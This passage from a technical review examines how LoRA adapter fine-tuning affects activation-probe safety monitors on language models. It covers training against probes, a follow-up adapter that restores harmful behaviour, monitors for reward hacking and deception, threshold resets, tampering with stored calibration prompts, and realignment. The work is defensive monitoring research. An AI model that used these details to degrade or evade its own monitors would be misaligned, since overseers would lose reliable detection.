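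Training for honesty gave more natural results. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated probes at layers 20 to 35, using examples that instructed the model to deceive. They tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The replies stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise in the prompt.

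These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the best of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 prompts they report results on, so the chosen checkpoint may have scored well partly by chance. The harmfulness results don't have this problem because they come from a separate set of prompts.

### Could a new probe still read the signal?

The refit AUROCs in the table fell by at most 0.04. For honesty, they were 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 after it. The researchers also tested refit probes on other datasets, where most changes were within 0.02. The largest loss there was 0.06, from 0.97 to 0.91, for the Mistral model trained against 16 nonlinear probes, which would count as a big drop by Duan's criterion.

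Reporting only the best layer's result can hide losses at other layers. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to probe. A developer whose monitor has to use one of those layers would get worse results than the table shows.

The main test also used replies from an existing dataset rather than the adapted model's own, so it does not address the coverage problem described earlier. A probe could pass the test and still miss the harmful replies that the adapted model continues to write.

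When the researchers ran a newly fitted probe on a harmless "bomb" recipe, it scored the word "bomb" highest. They take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but this probe, like other newly fitted probes, may only be responding to the words.

These results bear on a dispute about whether developers should train on a model's internals. Critics want to keep interpretability tools as an independent test, because a good score is weak evidence of safety if the model was trained to achieve it. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, defends research on the question but guesses that regularly retrained probes are more dangerous than frozen ones. Training against a retrained probe may make the model's representations hard for any probe to read, while a developer who used a frozen probe can probably fit another one later.

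The refits after frozen-probe training support the latter expectation. Readability fell only slightly under updated probes, except in those later layers. But 50 steps with a KL penalty is a weak test of Nanda's concern, which is about what happens as refitting and training continue.

### A later adapter can undo the training

A developer who trains one adapter against a probe may let a customer add another. To test a similar case, the researchers merged the probe-trained adapters into Llama and trained new rank-16 adapters on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful examples.

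The harm score of the model trained against 16 continuously updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. (The starting score differs from the 0.05 in the table because the researchers used a newer model as the judge.) The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its conventional refusal training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12 under the same treatment. The researchers suggest that the new adapter overrides the small change the first one made, but they did not test this or report whether a probe would have detected the return of the harmful behaviour.

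### Using the probe to choose between replies

A probe can guide training without letting the adapter lower the loss just by shifting the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model's probabilities.

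Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, and 10,000 toxic online comments. The original model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe scored the toxicity of each reply from the model's activations. The replies with the lowest and highest scores formed a preference pair, with the least toxic reply preferred. For comparison, they made a second set of pairs using a toxicity classifier that scored only the text, and a third using the average score of ten probes. They trained LoRA adapters on each set.

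Before training, 23% of replies to 100 test prompts were toxic. The table gives the results after training. "Held-out probes" are frozen probes that were not used in the training.

| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
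| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxicity, and the probes used in training still worked. Surprisingly, the probes did worst after training with the text classifier, which did not involve a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. Another, simpler reason the probe can survive this training is that its scores come from the original model and only decide the labels, so shifting the adapted model's activations along the probe's direction does not by itself reduce the loss.

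After classifier training, the refit AUROC was low, but the frozen held-out probes did better on the same model, so training had not erased all of the signal. The refit may have been poor because a less toxic model produces fewer toxic replies from which to fit a new probe. The whole study used one training seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

They also tried putting a frozen probe directly in the loss while training the model on toxic comments:

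loss = language-modelling loss + λ × probe's toxicity probability

Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 with the penalty, compared with 0.974 without it, and a refit probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe the scores mostly fell together and kept their order, in which case a lower threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

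Using ten probes instead of one made no difference to toxicity under the penalty, and held-out AUROC was about the same (0.943 against 0.947). Wehner and Fritz conclude that a varied set of probes adds little when a developer can refit the probe after training. Their preference results fit this less well, since a refit probe reached 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten. Only repeated runs could show whether that difference is real.

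In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also keep the adapted model's activations out of the training signal. They use reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward comes from probes on the original model's activations as it processes each correction. The model in training can therefore earn more reward only by changing its text, though it could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

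The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from changes the probe rewards made to the model itself. The rest came from monitoring the model's answers and inserting or applying corrections.

### Training an adapter to help the probe

The training objective can also reward accurate detection. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. In some versions, they trained the probe together with LoRA adapters in the layers before it. The probe's part of the loss penalises low scores on invented details and high scores on real ones, so lowering every score would not minimise it.

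They compared several versions on Llama-3.1-8B, with the loss

(1 − λ) × probe term + λ × KL term

The win rate in the table is how often a judge model preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's, so 50% means no change in quality. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Version | Probe AUROC | KL divergence from original | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
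| Linear probe, no adapter | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapter, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapter, weak KL penalty (λ = 0.01) | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| Adapter, strong KL penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The strong KL penalty kept about 90% of the gain in AUROC and cut the change in the model's outputs by about 96%. The weak penalty did not preserve the quality of the answers. A developer can therefore get a better detector with little harm to the model, but only if the penalty is given enough weight.

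The improvement also held on medical questions absent from the training data, where adapters raised AUROC from 0.856 to 0.896. The gain was similar in a 70-billion-parameter model, where AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.905 on the main test. These tests used a weak language-modelling penalty rather than the strong KL penalty. AUROC was again an incomplete measure of performance. On maths problems, the larger model's AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.875, but the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 69% to 65%.

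These gains may have come from the adapter teaching the model's earlier layers to compute a better signal, which in effect makes part of the model part of the detector. They therefore don't show that the original model already represented hallucinations more clearly than the linear probe could read. Obeso and colleagues did not test how the hallucination adapter affects other monitors on the same model, for which it would be just another update.

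An informal experiment posted on a forum suggests that improving a probe on one kind of deception can make it worse on others. The experimenter fitted a deception probe to Llama-3.1-8B using role-playing scenarios, then trained a rank-64 adapter with a KL penalty to improve the probe's performance on the same scenarios, aiming to make the model's lies easier to detect. The probe did better on new role-playing examples but worse on deception elicited by other kinds of prompt. Reducing the rank to about 32 helped the probe generalise, but did not restore it to its level before the adapter.

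## How should a monitor be checked and repaired after an adapter update?

The routine that takes the least effort is to run stored harmless prompts through the adapted model, count the alarms, and reset the threshold if the count has changed much. This corrects the false-positive rate but doesn't fix a probe that no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Such a probe needs to be realigned or refitted, and the evidence on realignment is mixed. All the results below come from open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters.

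### Checking the false-positive rate

The developer can measure the monitor's false-positive rate by running the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the adapted model and counting how many scores reach the old threshold. This requires the original prompts but no new labels.

At a 1% target the count is noisy. A set of 1,000 prompts produces about ten alarms, and sampling alone can easily make that 4 or 16. Shire and Kim therefore also estimate the change from the mean and standard deviation, which depend on all 1,000 scores. If T is the threshold, m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and m₁ and s₁ are the values after it, then

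estimated ratio = Q[(T − m₁)/s₁] / Q[(T − m₀)/s₀]

Here Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The check raises a flag if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Unlike the two-moment model described earlier, the check assumes normally distributed scores, and Shire and Kim tested it on prompts that were not used to estimate the mean and spread.

The table compares four checks on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first phase. A combination counts as damaged if the false-positive rate on the separate test prompts rose or fell by at least a factor of two.

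| Check | Data needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan's limits on AUROC | Labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of alarms | Stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | Stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | Stored harmless prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test for a change in the score distribution flags almost half of the cases where the monitor is undamaged, because scores can change a good deal without many prompts crossing the threshold.

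On the nine Mistral adapter runs, at 17 layers each, the estimate flagged 95.9% of the damaged cases and cleared 98.8% of the undamaged ones. The AUROC rule flagged 4.3% of the damaged cases. The estimate's high detection rate comes mostly from the safety adapters, which shifted the scores a long way. The Alpaca adapters damaged very few layers, and the estimate flagged only 11% of those.

The estimate can also flag damage where there is none. When Shire and Kim added artificial shifts to the first-phase scores, the estimate cleared only 57% of the undamaged cases, and most of its mistakes followed downward shifts. A flag is therefore a good reason to score more prompts before changing anything. A developer with too many monitors to check at once can use Duan's predictor to decide which to check first.

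### Checking for missed attacks

The developer needs labelled harmful prompts to test whether the monitor still catches them, because harmless prompts can't show this. The developer should also count detections separately for each category of harm, because a large drop in one category may barely change the overall rate. If a tenth of the test prompts concern one category and detection there falls from 80% to 30%, overall detection drops by only 5 points, assuming the other categories are unchanged.

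The developer should keep these prompts secret and never use them to train the probe or set its threshold. Shire and Kim tested this idea on models they had deliberately updated to weaken detection in one of three categories. They held back between 47 and 99 harmful prompts per category and looked for the largest fall in detection. Among the more strongly altered models, this check flagged all eight in which detection in the targeted category had fallen by at least 10 points at both the old threshold and a re-set one. At least five of the eight had passed both the AUROC check and the estimated-rate check.

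The check raised no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but only because its designers chose the cutoff to ensure this. They also designed it after seeing what the other checks had missed, and did not test it against an opponent who had prepared for it. It measures the size of a loss only roughly, since with 47 prompts, each one changes the result by about 2 percentage points. It covers only the categories for which the developer has prompts.

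### Re-setting the threshold

The developer resets the threshold to the score that 1% of the stored harmless prompts reach on the adapted model. The probe stays the same, and the check has already produced the scores.

Re-setting the threshold returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells, which were released model updates rather than adapters. It also worked on the 30 rank-1 adapters that Shire and Kim had trained to shift the scores. Those averages cover many random splits of the prompts, and any single re-set is less exact. With 1,000 prompts, the actual false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points around the 1% target. With 5,000, that would fall to about 0.14.

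Re-setting the threshold does not necessarily restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe's detection rate at the re-set threshold fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on harmful Aegis prompts and from 71.3% to 62.6% on WildGuardMix. In the other seven cells, it stayed close to its old level or rose. Where detection has fallen, moving the threshold again can recover it only by allowing more false alarms.

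The stored prompts have to come from the population the developer used to set the original threshold. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that harmless prompts from another population left the rate off target.

Recent traffic is a risky substitute because nobody knows how much of it is harmful. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5% afterwards, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe detected only about 20% to 32% of harmful prompts. With this method, a rise in attacks just after an update would raise the threshold and cause the probe to miss a larger share of them.

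Stored prompts avoid that problem only if nobody can tamper with them. In Shire and Kim's tests, corrupting a small share of the prompts made the re-set alarm miss nearly all harmful requests. The developer should restrict who can edit the prompt file and, before each use, verify its checksum, a short code that reveals any alteration.

### Realignment

If the update has damaged the ranking itself, the developer can convert the adapted model's activations back to the old coordinates and keep using the old probe. Duan writes the repaired monitor as

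h(Aφ′(x))

where φ′(x) is the adapted model's activation on prompt x, A is a matrix and h is the frozen probe. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where an adapter moved the signal from the first coordinate to the second, A would move it back.

To fit A, the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the adapted model. Each prompt gives a pair of activations, φ(x) and φ′(x), and the developer chooses A to bring Aφ′(x) as close as possible to φ(x) across all the pairs. Fitting A does not use the probe, so one map can serve every probe at that layer. But each adapter and layer needs its own map, and the developer must still have the original model or its stored activations.

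Duan tested realignment on the 216-cell grid. The probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

That standard is lenient, but the typical results were much better than it required. Realignment brought the privacy probe, which had lost the most AUROC, back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probe reached 0.954 to 0.958, up from an original 0.951. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts, and both made the probes much worse.

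### Why realignment can restore the ranking and not the alarm rate

Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map on stored harmless prompts. A ridge map can stretch, shrink and mix directions, but its fit penalizes large matrix entries. A rotation (an orthogonal Procrustes map, which also allows reflections) preserves all distances. They kept the old probe and threshold and counted the cases in which the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

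| Updates | Off target with a ridge map | Off target with a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Adapter runs | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

None of the realigned probes was stale by Duan's AUROC limits, so the two studies' ranking results are consistent. The disappointing result concerns the threshold, for which Duan reports no false-positive rate.

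A map can easily restore a monitor's AUROC without restoring its false-positive and detection rates at a fixed threshold. If a map shrinks every score in the earlier normal example by 20% and the threshold stays at 2.326, the AUROC is still 0.983, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18% and detection falls from 75% to 54%.

The penalty in a ridge map encourages this kind of shrinkage, especially when the developer has only 1,000 prompts to fit a matrix of nearly 17 million numbers. That would explain why the rotation did better, but Shire and Kim's tests of the explanation gave mixed results.

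The two studies also tried to repair probes in different conditions. Duan's 111 probes had lost ranking ability, whereas none of Shire and Kim's frozen probes was stale before realignment, so realignment had little to restore but could still disturb the scores. Nobody seems to have tested whether it can return a badly damaged probe to its old operating point.

A developer who realigns should therefore reset the threshold on the realigned scores, preferably using harmless prompts that were not used to fit A, because the map may fit its own prompts unusually well. The developer should also check the ranking. Shire and Kim report that in the anonymous submission *Fighting the Drift*, label-free alignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes, but sometimes did not match the refit or left the probe worse than before.

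### Refitting with labels

A probe needs a refit if, after realignment, it still ranks prompts badly or detects too few harmful prompts at an acceptable false-positive rate. Duan recommends labelled retraining only in these cases. Realignment succeeded in every cell of the grid that needed repair, so the grid provides little evidence of how well more demanding repairs would work.

If a probe reads prompts, a developer who kept its labelled training prompts can run them through the adapted model and refit the probe without labelling anything new, because an adapter doesn't change whether a prompt is harmful. Refitting a probe that reads the model's replies takes more work, because the adapted model writes new replies that someone has to label.

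The refit probe's scores are on a new scale, so it needs a new threshold and a test on prompts it was not trained on. The probe also can't cover behaviour that the labels never included.

### One monitor for many adapters

A company that serves hundreds of adapters may not be able to refit a probe for each one. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fitted one monitor on two rank-32 adapters and applied it unchanged to four others. The monitor looks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the rule that scores its answer instead of doing the task.

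One of the two training adapters was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. The test adapters were fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacks. The monitor feeds sparse-autoencoder features from the last four layers into linear classifiers and averages their outputs over the whole answer. Wilhelm and colleagues scored its decisions against GPT-4o's labels for the answers using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught and has a maximum of 1.

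| Share of hacking examples | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

So one monitor can work on adapters it was not fitted on. But every test adapter was trained on a blend of the two datasets used for the training adapters, which is a much easier case than a customer's unrelated adapter. The classifiers also learned to tell the two training adapters apart, so they may partly be detecting the adapter rather than the hacking, as Zolfaghari's honesty probes may have done. The fixed threshold of 0.5 was not chosen to give a particular false-positive rate.

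The anchored probes described earlier are another option, but the developer has to build them before the update. Bakker and Louizos measure the distance to each reference prompt as an angle, and these angles do not change if an adapter rotates all the activations together. After an update, the developer only has to run the reference prompts through the new model and does not need labels.

The method slightly lowers AUROC on the original model, from 0.965 to 0.949 on one safety dataset and from 0.886 to 0.875 on another. But the probes that combined several layers lost less AUROC under LoRA than ordinary probes did. A smaller loss of AUROC does not establish that an old threshold still gives the intended alarm rate, so the developer has to check that separately.

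### A worked checklist

Suppose a company serves a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a probe for harmful requests, and has set the threshold at 3.0 for a 1% false-positive rate. It keeps the original model, the probe's labelled training prompts, 2,000 stored harmless prompts, and 300 held-back harmful prompts, 100 in each of three categories. A customer submits an adapter trained on medical conversations. With invented numbers, the company might proceed like this:

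1. Verify the checksums of the stored prompts, then run all 2,300 stored and held-back prompts through the adapted model.
2. Check the false-positive rate on half of the harmless prompts. Their mean score has risen from −2.0 to −1.2 and the standard deviation from 2.15 to 2.4. The threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and is now 1.75 above it, so the estimated rate has risen from 1% to 4%. The count agrees, with 43 alarms instead of 10.
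3. Re-set the threshold on those 1,000 prompts, which moves it to about 4.4. The other 1,000 harmless prompts set off 12 alarms, close enough to the target.
4. Compare detection in each category with its level before the update. Fraud has gone from 78 to 76 and weapons from 81 to 80, but drugs has fallen from 74 to 45. The new threshold has restored the alarm rate and left a gap in one category.
5. Fit a realignment map on other unlabelled prompts, re-set the threshold on the realigned scores, and repeat the tests in steps 3 and 4. Detection for drugs rises to 58, which is still too low.
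6. Refit the probe on its labelled training prompts, set a new threshold, and test again. Detection for drugs is now 73, and the other categories have not fallen. The held-back prompts stay out of the refit.
7. Collect new harmful and similar harmless cases from the adapted model's medical conversations, label them, and test the probe on those too.
8. Store the adapter, probe and threshold together as one version, and start again at step 1 when the customer changes the adapter. If any category had still fallen short after step 7, the company should not have served the adapter with this probe as its only safeguard.

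## Can an adapter be trained so that the monitor keeps working?

An adapter can be trained so that the monitor keeps working, if "working" means giving the same score to the same text. A developer can guarantee this by keeping the adapter out of the layers below the probe, or by switching the adapter off while the probe reads the activations. With either method, the probe can't read what the adapter computes. Several published methods put looser constraints on fine-tuning to preserve a model's refusals. The evidence for them is mostly about the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that a frozen probe would raise alarms at the same rate.

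The results below on layer placement, second passes and projections are derivations from the equations given earlier, not experimental findings.

### Adapting only the layers above the probe

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe reads the residual stream after layer 12, and the developer puts adapters only on layers 13 to 32. For a given text, the first 12 layers have the same weights and inputs as before. The change in their activations, E, is therefore zero at every token, and the probe's score stays the same. Its ranking and false-positive rate on stored prompts also stay exactly the same, whatever the adapter's rank or training data. This holds for nonlinear probes too.

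The guarantee applies only to fixed text. If the probe monitors the model's replies, the alarm rate can still change because the adapted model may write different replies.

The probe also can't detect anything that the later layers have learned to compute. If the adapter enables layer 20 to decode enciphered requests, the first 12 layers still process those requests as they did before fine-tuning, so the probe's scores for them don't change.

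How much freezing the layers below a probe reduces task performance depends on the probe's depth. Bakker and Louizos place their ordinary probes at 80% of the model's depth, which would leave only six or seven of 32 layers to adapt. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the loss from freezing layers. Plain LoRA tuning raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on a reasoning task from 41.6% to 66.0%, while a method that freezes the layers most important for safety reached only 59.6%. Those layers are not necessarily the ones below a probe, so the loss from freezing the latter could be larger or smaller.

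### Running the text again without the adapter

If the adapter is unmerged, the developer can put it on any layer and run each text a second time with the adapter switched off. The probe reads the activations from this second pass, so its score for a given text is again unchanged. If the adapter is merged, the developer needs a copy of the original weights for the second pass.

The second pass can stop at the probed layer. In a 32-layer model, it adds about 38% to the computation in the layers for a probe at layer 12, and about 78% for one at layer 25. To monitor a reply as the model writes it, the system must also process every new token twice in the lower layers and store a second record of the earlier tokens for the attention blocks. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation and memory, and the second pass removes much of that advantage.

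The probe now measures how the base model represents the text. It can still flag a harmful reply written in plain language, but it has no access to knowledge or intent encoded in the adapted model's activations.

Running a truth probe on the base model can occasionally be an advantage. The probe would be unaffected by false facts implanted by an adapter, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, so it might flag the false statements. It still couldn't show whether the adapted model was lying or mistaken.

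### Keeping the adapter out of the probe's direction

A less drastic approach restricts the directions in which the adapter can write. When an adapted matrix writes directly to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the score is

(α/r) wᵀBAx

where wᵀB lists the dot products of w with each column of B. If wᵀB = 0, this contribution is zero for every input x. The developer can enforce the condition after each training step by replacing B with

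B − w(wᵀB)/(w·w)

which removes the part of each column that lies along w. For example, if w is (0, 1, 0), the column (0, ½, ½) becomes (0, 0, ½).

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the matrix B of a rank-16 adapter has 65,536 entries, and the constraint imposes 16 equations on them. A hundred probes with independent directions would impose 1,600 equations, about 2.4% of the number of entries. The loss of capacity is small, but the adapter could still perform worse on a task that depends on movement along w.

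The constraint is simplest for the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block, because both write directly to the residual stream. Adapters on other matrices change the stream indirectly, and the constraint does not remove their effect.

The matrices that write to the stream also seem to matter for learning. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze A and trained only selected entries of B. The most useful entries were concentrated in the two output matrices and in the attention value matrix, which reaches the stream through the attention output matrix. But the choice of entries hardly mattered in supervised fine-tuning. With 100,000 random entries trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.1% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for full LoRA and 68.7% before training.

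The choice of entries mattered much more in reinforcement learning. With 10,000 random entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on school maths problems only rose from 9.5% to 9.8%, while 10,000 well-chosen entries raised it to 64.2%. A constraint on B might therefore hurt performance more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, but these experiments removed individual entries rather than a probe's direction, so they can't confirm this.

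Even a perfect projection does not fix the score, because later blocks respond to everything else the adapter writes. Suppose the developer adapts only the matrices that write to the stream and constrains all of them. If f is a block's original computation, the change in the probe's score is the sum, over all blocks below the probe, of

w·[f(h + E) − f(h)]

The sum was not zero in the earlier three-dimensional example, where a later layer carried the adapter's change into the coordinate that the probe read. It is guaranteed to be zero only if just one matrix below the probe is adapted and that matrix is the last to write to the stream before the probe reads it.

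Blocks also usually rescale their inputs to a standard size. If an adapter changes (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1) and the next block rescales its input to length 1, the second coordinate becomes 0.41 instead of 0.45, although the adapter did not write to it.

A developer could instead penalise the change in the score itself:

loss = task loss + λ × average of (w·E)² over stored prompts

This accounts for every way the adapter affects the score, but only on the stored prompts. A KL penalty on the model's outputs does not directly control w·E.

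The developer should apply the penalty only to prompts that the original probe already scores correctly. If the prompts include enciphered harmful requests that the base model couldn't read, the penalty would train the adapted model to keep the harmfulness score low even if it learns to read them.

### Penalising movement along the refusal direction

Du and colleagues use a similar penalty to preserve refusals. At each layer, they define the refusal direction as the average activation on malicious instructions minus the average on benign ones, scaled to length 1. Earlier research had found that amplifying activations along this direction makes models refuse and removing it makes them comply. During LoRA fine-tuning the direction drifted, most sharply in the first pass through the training data.

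If u is the refusal direction, their method, ProCon, trains the adapter with

loss = task loss + λ × sum of |u·E|

The sum covers all layers and all reply tokens in the training data. For a probe with weights u, |u·E| is exactly the size of the change in its score.

The table gives results for rank-8 adapters on LLaMA2-7B, trained on reasoning problems and ordinary conversations. Attack success is averaged over six sets of harmful prompts, and any reply without a recognised refusal phrase counts as a success.

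| Method | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| Plain LoRA tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Freezing safety-critical layers | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| Plain tuning with 1,000 safety examples | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| ProCon, light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| ProCon, strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| ProCon, strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% |

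The light penalty didn't reduce task accuracy here, but a strong penalty throughout training did. The light penalty worked less well on LLaMA3-8B, where attack success fell only from 71.3% to 62.7%. A strong penalty at the start worked better, but on top of the usual ten epochs it required about four more for the two Llama models and 16 more for Qwen2-7B. Safety examples roughly halved this extra training.

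Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, constrains the weights after training by projecting the adapter's update onto a subspace associated with safety. In Du and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on the reasoning task and 3.4 points on school maths problems. Du and colleagues developed a competing method, so Safe LoRA might do better with different settings.

Du and colleagues measured behaviour and re-estimated the refusal direction after tuning. ProCon kept the new direction closer to the old one, but that would not guarantee that a monitor flags the same inputs as before. If an adapter adds the same vector to every activation, both averages move together and their difference, the refusal direction, stays the same, but every score on a frozen probe may rise or fall.

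The penalty resists such a shift, so it seems a promising starting point for protecting a monitor. However, the best version of ProCon removes the penalty before the main phase of training, when a probe's scores could still move. A direct test would repeat Shire and Kim's Mistral runs with a penalty on w·E and measure the false-positive rate, detection and task accuracy. The safety adapters would be especially informative because they moved the old threshold so far off target.

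### Other ways to constrain the update

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, try to steer training away from harmful behaviour without fixing any direction in advance. Their "probe" is a vector added to the model's activations during training, not a monitor.

One study compared the weight changes that would improve an ordinary task with those that would make harmful replies more likely. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and epochs, which may explain why harmless training data can damage safety. The study's method uses pairs of safe and harmful replies to adjust a vector added to the model, then trains the model on the task with that vector in place. This is meant to make the task update less likely to follow the harmful direction.

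Across three models, the average harmful score was 23.1% with this method, compared with 37.4% after standard fine-tuning and 32.5% before any tuning. Wu and colleagues report that task performance remained competitive, although each training step took more computation. These results measure what the models write, and a method that changes activations to make behaviour safer could still disrupt a frozen probe, as the safety adapters on Mistral did.

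*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) constrains the LoRA update. It divides each layer's update into an alignment-critical part and a task-specific part so that it can penalise them differently. It makes this division using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights.

The paper cites the sizes of the two parts across 30 layers as evidence that they are separable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because projecting any update onto a subspace splits it into two perpendicular parts, whether or not alignment and the task are independent. The subspace also depends on what matters for alignment, so it may not contain the direction of a particular company's privacy or fraud probe.

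Another option is to choose which components may change. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, did this to adapt small models to languages with little training data. They identified the attention heads that support correct sentiment classification in Indonesian, then trained only those heads and the normalisation layers on a related language such as Javanese. In Llama-3.2-1B, they trained about 63 of 512 heads and updated 2.4% of the parameters that full fine-tuning would update. The method trains the selected original weights directly and masks updates to the rest, without using LoRA.

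Disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for an equal number of random heads outside the circuit, so the method had found heads that mattered for accuracy. Training this circuit was competitive with full fine-tuning on the new languages and preserved more of the model's performance on the original one.

To protect a monitor, a developer would want to do the reverse by finding the monitoring circuit, freezing it and training everything else. The controls in this study are somewhat encouraging, because training heads outside the circuit sometimes matched full fine-tuning on the new language. But an adapter that changes an earlier component can change the inputs to the frozen heads, and so what they compute. Nur'aini and colleagues tested accuracy, forgetting and robustness to small changes in the text, but not a frozen monitor.

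### Building a probe that tolerates the adapter

The developer can also leave the adapter alone and use the anchored probes introduced earlier. For an activation h and a reference activation, or anchor, a, the angle that the probe uses is

arccos[(h·a)/(|h||a|)]

With 300 anchors, an ordinary linear probe receives 300 angles instead of several thousand coordinates. The "local" version uses activations from one layer. The "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so the developer doesn't have to choose a layer.

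After an update, the developer can either keep the old anchor activations or recompute them by running the anchor prompts through the new model. Suppose the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt's activation is (1, 1), at 45° to both. If an adapter rotates all the activations by 30°, the prompt's angles to the new anchors are still 45°, but its angles to the old ones become 75° and 15°. New anchors should therefore work better when drift is mostly a common rotation.

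Bakker and Louizos tested both choices after training refusal adapters on two Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the mean change in AUROC, where one point is 0.01. The global probes combine the six layers that Duan used, and the ordinary and local results are averages over those same layers.

| Model and update | Ordinary | Global, old anchors | Global, new anchors | Local, old anchors | Local, new anchors |
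|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 | −6.8 | −4.0 |
| 3B, LoRA, 512 examples | −8.0 | −3.6 | −6.5 | −4.0 | −2.6 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −4.2 | −3.4 | −7.4 | −6.8 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −3.3 | −5.8 | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −8.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −13.0 | −6.7 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 examples | −5.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −6.5 | −3.3 |
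| 7B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −4.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −6.7 | −3.4 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −5.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −7.5 | −4.4 |

Global probes lost much less than ordinary probes in every row. New anchors helped the local probes in seven of the eight rows, as the rotation argument predicts, but they rarely helped the global ones and sometimes made them clearly worse. Resistance to rotation therefore can't be the main reason the global probes did well. A developer who uses global probes should keep the old anchors unless a test shows that new ones work better.

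The advantage may come from using several layers at once. On the 7B model, local probes with old anchors lost more than ordinary probes, so anchoring alone did not help. An ordinary linear probe on the same six layers would help test this explanation, but that comparison is missing. The formula also matters. When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine instead of the angle, the global probes' losses on the 3B model rose from 3.3–4.2 points to 6.3–7.7 points.

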